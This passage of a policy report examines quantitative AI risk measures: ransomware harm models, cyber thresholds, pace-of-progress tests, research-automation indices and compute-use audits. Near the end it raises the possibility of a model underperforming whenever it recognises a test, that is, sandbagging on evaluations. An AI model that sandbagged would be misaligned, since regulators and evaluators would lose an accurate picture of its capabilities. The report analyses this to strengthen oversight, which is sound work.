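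The 6.4% is the product of the chances of success at each step, because an attack has to get through all of them. The researchers give an attacker a 65% chance of spreading through the company's network, 90% of collecting the data, 90% of controlling the malware from outside and 80% of encrypting the files. Together, these four steps have a 42% chance of success, and the remaining steps, such as getting into the network, lower it to 6.4%. The damage consists of $650,000 in recovery costs and an average of $165,000 in ransom, since about 30% of victims pay and the researchers assume an average payment of $550,000.

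The team checked the result against what criminals are known to earn. If everyone in the ransomware business earned as much as these gangs, ransoms would total about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million that the cryptocurrency analysis firm Chainalysis reported for 2024. This supports the estimates of the number of successful attacks and the size of the ransoms, but it does not test the estimate of recovery costs, which make up four fifths of the damage.

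To account for AI, the researchers linked each factor to tasks from two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. They asked nine cybersecurity experts questions such as how many gangs there would be if AI could solve a particular task. The experts gave a best guess and a range, discussed their answers and then estimated again. A computer drew values from one expert's ranges at a time and multiplied them. Repeating this many times produced a distribution of possible harm instead of a single figure.

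The human experts covered only the ransomware scenario. For the others, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds. With the AI available in late 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose most in the amateur phishing scenario.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. When these estimates were multiplied together, the two groups' estimates of the increase in harm could differ more than tenfold. The simulated experts were also very unsure of some quantities. The middle 90% of their distribution for the number of gangs using late-2025 AI ran from about 4 to 58.

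In the two remaining scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, expected harm fell when attackers had AI. The simulated experts thought that the tools might get in skilled attackers' way, but part of the fall came from how they expressed uncertainty. For quantities, the model calculates an average as

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

Suppose the baseline number of attackers is most likely 10, with a range of 5 to 65, which gives an average of 18.3. If a simulated expert's forecast is that AI will raise the most likely number to 12, but with a range of only 9 to 15, the average falls to 12. The model then has fewer attackers on average, even though the forecast was for an increase.

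The real-world data are also weak. Criminals rarely publish their failures, victims often keep attacks quiet, and one survey found that the average ransom payment had halved in a year. The model assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to AI and that defenders do not improve in response, which probably biases its estimates upward. The simulated experts' caution probably has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

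Expected value also doesn't distinguish a steady loss from a small chance of catastrophe. A certain loss of $10 million a year has the same expected harm as a 1% chance each year of losing $1 billion, but a government would prepare for them very differently. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extreme events separately and acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a given amount.

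### A common threshold for cyberattacks

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach to compare different companies' rules. Its main example is a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI introduced safeguards under its cyber threshold. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

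Their risk model adds a multiplier for exposure. It is 1 if anyone can use the AI model through a public connection, less than 1 if only vetted customers can, and possibly more than 1 if anyone can download it. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in cyber harm. Keeping the added harm below $1 billion a year would require safeguards that cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

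Anterola and colleagues chose these inputs themselves and describe them as illustrations. They adjusted their figures for different crimes to add up to an outside estimate of global cybercrime costs, which is $500 billion a year with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They took the $1 billion limit from California's definition of a single catastrophic incident, but compare it with the annual total from many small crimes. About 73% of the added harm comes from phishing and other common crimes, where defenders can use AI too. Excluding all the added harm from those crimes would still leave about $18 billion, so their conclusion about public access would hold, though it might not if other inputs were wrong.

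Their proposed trigger avoids the dollar figures. A company would have to add safeguards once its model could complete the break-in with a budget of 100 million tokens. They also require the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. This is meant to stop one lucky run from triggering the safeguards, but a single success puts the lower end above zero however many attempts fail. A minimum success rate, such as 5%, would protect better against luck, but the researchers prefer zero because any other number is easier to dispute.

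They do not propose an equivalent trigger for biological weapons. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can observe how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people they kill. A model with the same formula would contain little except expert guesses, with no record of attacks to correct them.

### Thresholds on the pace of progress

Automated AI research is harder to fit into a harm formula, because faster progress could cause many kinds of harm. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose measuring how fast a company's models improve. OpenAI's policy sets a threshold at five times the 2024 speed, sustained for several months, and Anthropic's sets one at twice the speed expected without significant help from AI. Google DeepMind's policy refers to substantial acceleration without giving a number.

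The two numerical thresholds can be equivalent. A company working at five times its normal speed for three months gains an extra (5 − 1) × 0.25 = 1 year of progress. At twice its normal speed for a year, it gains (2 − 1) × 1, also one extra year. Anterola and colleagues chose the fivefold version as the common minimum and turned it into a test based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the combined benchmark score described earlier:

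r_n = (C_n − C_{n−1}) / (t_n − t_{n−1}).

C_n is the score of a company's newest leading model, C_{n−1} is the score of the one before it, and the t values are their release dates. The company crosses the threshold if, over a period of three months or more, r_n is at least five times r_0, the company's earlier rate of improvement. If the company releases models more often than every three months, the comparison uses an older model.

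Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, 134 days after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145, which is a rate of 43.6 points a year. That is 2.66 times the rate between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 16.4 points a year, so the company did not cross the threshold.

A company could progress at 2.66 times its old speed forever without crossing the proposed test's threshold. It would gain an extra year of progress in about seven months, and an extra year is the amount Anterola and colleagues used to equate the two policies. A test based on accumulated extra progress would detect this sustained speedup, which the proposed test misses because it detects only short, very fast bursts.

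The test also covers only past work. Mythos Preview's score reflects research done before the model existed, so it cannot measure how much the model will speed up work on its successors. The cause of the speedup is also unclear from the score, since the company might have just bought more chips. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether spending on computing has jumped and whether AI has improved at research tasks. They also argue that unusually fast progress deserves extra precautions whatever its cause, because defenders have less time to prepare. That is a good reason for caution, but it does not justify calling the threshold a measure of automated research.

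### Research led by Claude

Anthropic tracks automation more directly. In September 2026, it reported that Claude, under human supervision, had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, compared with less than 1% in February. Yet Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress. METR's November estimate, described earlier, was about twofold, with a range of 1.3 to 3, which is too wide to show whether the company has passed that mark.

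The two findings are compatible. Suppose the 26% is a share of working time, and Claude makes that part instantaneous while the rest takes as long as before. By Amdahl's law, research as a whole becomes only 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. Progress may speed up by less, because faster researchers still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Anthropic's policy likewise does not treat a doubling of researchers' productivity as a doubling of progress.

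The share can also rise without Claude replacing any human work. If a company with 100 projects led by people adds 35 small ones led by Claude, Claude leads 26% of the projects, but the original 100 may be moving no faster. On the other hand, the index could greatly understate acceleration if Claude mostly helps on projects that people lead.

The index is still useful as an early sign, since automation should show up in daily work before it affects a new model's scores. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so part of the increase could come from how those models judge leadership. To check this, an outside reviewer could rate a sample of the same projects without seeing Claude's ratings, then compare the two sets of ratings.

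### How companies divide their compute

In 2026, several groups proposed slowing AI research by moving computing power to other uses. The think tank IFP suggests setting thresholds for automated research and encouraging companies that exceed them to put more resources into spreading the benefits of existing AI. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes an option to make companies use all their compute to run models rather than improve them. Enforcers would need to know what companies are using their chips for.

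*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a public account of how AI companies use their compute, perhaps every two weeks. Each company would log every job on its chips, including who started it, how long it ran and on what hardware. It would convert usage on different chips into a common unit and use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs by purpose. A third-party auditor would check the result.

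In Dean and Larsen's example, research that makes models more capable takes 64% of the compute, serving customers 19%, safeguards against misuse 4% and other research 4%. Another 7% is idle. The last 2% also serves customers, but they count it towards capabilities because the company later trains on the conversations. That brings the capabilities total to 66%. In their example of a company that has slowed down, the capabilities total is 20%, and 51% of compute serves customers.

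Unlike training compute, these shares include experiments and failed runs as well as the training of finished models. They need to be reported with the total, because a company that doubles its compute and cuts the share for capabilities from 66% to 40% still uses 21% more compute for capabilities research than before. More efficient methods could also speed up research on the same compute.

Sorting the jobs is the hardest part, because a project that makes a model follow instructions more reliably might make it both safer and more useful. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. This makes it harder to hide capabilities research under a safety label, but a company with a low figure for other research is not necessarily neglecting safety.

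### The call for a science of measurement

*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) calls for better metrology, the science of measurement, so that assessments of AI risk become precise and repeatable. Its list of research priorities grew out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Chinese research institutes.

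Repeatability means that another laboratory running the same test should get about the same result. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the same puzzle games, described earlier, show how much AI test results can differ when testers haven't agreed on the conditions. A repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing, and Song and colleagues treat validity as a separate requirement.

They also hope that better quantitative methods will reduce the need for large safety margins. Suppose a regulator wants to keep expected harm below $1 billion, and an estimate could be too low by a factor of ten. A cautious regulator would reject any model with an estimate above $100 million. If better evidence cut the possible error to a factor of two, the limit could rise to $500 million. Companies would also benefit, because they could release some safe models that the lower limit would have blocked.

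The document sets a research agenda but does not provide tools for measuring risk. Song and colleagues describe quantitative risk assessment as an important open area of research, and the wide disagreements in the cyber models published later that year suggest they were right.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is false precision. A figure of $102 million a year looks exact, but several of its inputs are informed guesses. Murray and colleagues reply that publishing exact numbers lets experts see where they disagree, whereas two people who both call a risk "high" may never discover that they mean different things. An earlier paper from the same project, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), points out that the US nuclear regulator also uses expert judgement to estimate the risks of power plants.

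This is a convincing defence of the models as research tools. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but think the results can help rank risks. Even the rankings need care, because the formula for averages made some threats look smaller than the simulated experts' best guesses implied.

The pace test has a similar but smaller problem. Anterola and colleagues read the scores from a chart, and if each score could be off by one point, the ratio for Mythos Preview could range from about 2.1 to 3.4. That whole range is below the threshold of five, so the result would not change, but a company close to the threshold could dispute its result over a single point.

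Self-reporting is a bigger problem for the automation index and the compute accounts, because both rely on a company's internal records. Dean and Larsen want companies to include their accounts in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial disclosures, where false statements carry real liability. They expect executives to check the figures more carefully if they could be punished for errors. Independent testers can run the simulated break-in for the cyber threshold themselves. But Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that no existing body can enforce a threshold shared by all companies, and that SB 53 penalises developers only for breaking their own rules.

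Secrecy limits what even an honest auditor can check. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that much of the best information about automated research stays inside companies, which could leave the government and the public unprepared for a sudden acceleration. Some customers' contracts also forbid an AI company to keep their conversations. Under Dean and Larsen's plan, the company would log the amount of computing for these customers but not the text, so an auditor could not read the conversations to check what the computing was for. Song and colleagues propose secure facilities where outsiders can test models without exposing trade secrets or making theft easier. These facilities would help an auditor reach a conclusion, but the public would still have to trust that conclusion.

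These measures take very different amounts of work. The pace test needs only a few scores and dates. The ransomware model needed up to 50 estimates from each of nine experts in each of two rounds, up to 900 in all, and the researchers had to approach 43 people to find those nine. Murray and colleagues hope that simulated experts will make this practical, but the tenfold disagreement with human experts is a serious obstacle. The risk models also become outdated quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench's tasks when the team built its risk models, but by July 2026 the best result was about 93%, so Anterola and colleagues rejected the benchmark as saturated.

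Companies could also game every one of these measures. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview 134 days later, its measured rate of progress would have fallen from 2.66 times the old rate to 1.33 times. Anterola and colleagues suggest instead using the date a model became available inside the company, with audits if necessary. A developer could lower its estimated cyber risk by training a model to do badly on the benchmarks behind the estimate. Song and colleagues recommend keeping tests secure and updating them, which would make this harder but would not stop a model from underperforming whenever it recognised a test.

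With compute accounts, a company could label capabilities research as something else or run it on another company's chips. Dean and Larsen would have each report describe perhaps 30 projects from outside capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If 5% of that compute were mislabelled, a report would include at least one mislabelled project with probability

1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 79%.

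At 1%, the chance would be only 26% per report, but over a year of fortnightly reports at least one would almost certainly appear. Someone would still have to recognise it from the company's description, and the sample would not include work on chips that the company left out of its records.

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method could not reliably verify a slowdown if companies tried to cheat. They argue that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of all compute, a company reporting 20% for capabilities research might be using 26%, nearly a third more than it reports. Audits that accurate could confirm a large cut from 66%, but could not detect small differences between competitors.

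The measures also differ in how much warning they give and who could check them:

| Measure | What it shows | How early it comes | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative risk model | Rough size of the expected harm and the assumptions behind it | Before release, if experts have already made the estimates | Anyone can check published arithmetic, but only specialists can judge the estimates |
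| Simulated break-in | Whether a model can complete a whole attack on a fixed budget | Before release | Independent testers with access to the model |
| Pace-of-progress threshold | Whether a company's models are improving much faster than before | After the faster progress has produced a model | Anyone for released models with public scores, auditors for internal ones |
| Research automation index | How much of a company's research AI leads | During the research, before new models show the results | The company, or reviewers with access to its projects |
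| Compute-use disclosure | How much computing goes into making models more capable | Within weeks, often before the resulting model exists | Auditors with access to the company's logs and chips |
| Repeat test by a second laboratory | Whether a result depends on who ran the test | Before release, if the second laboratory gets early access | Any laboratory with the same model, tasks and settings |
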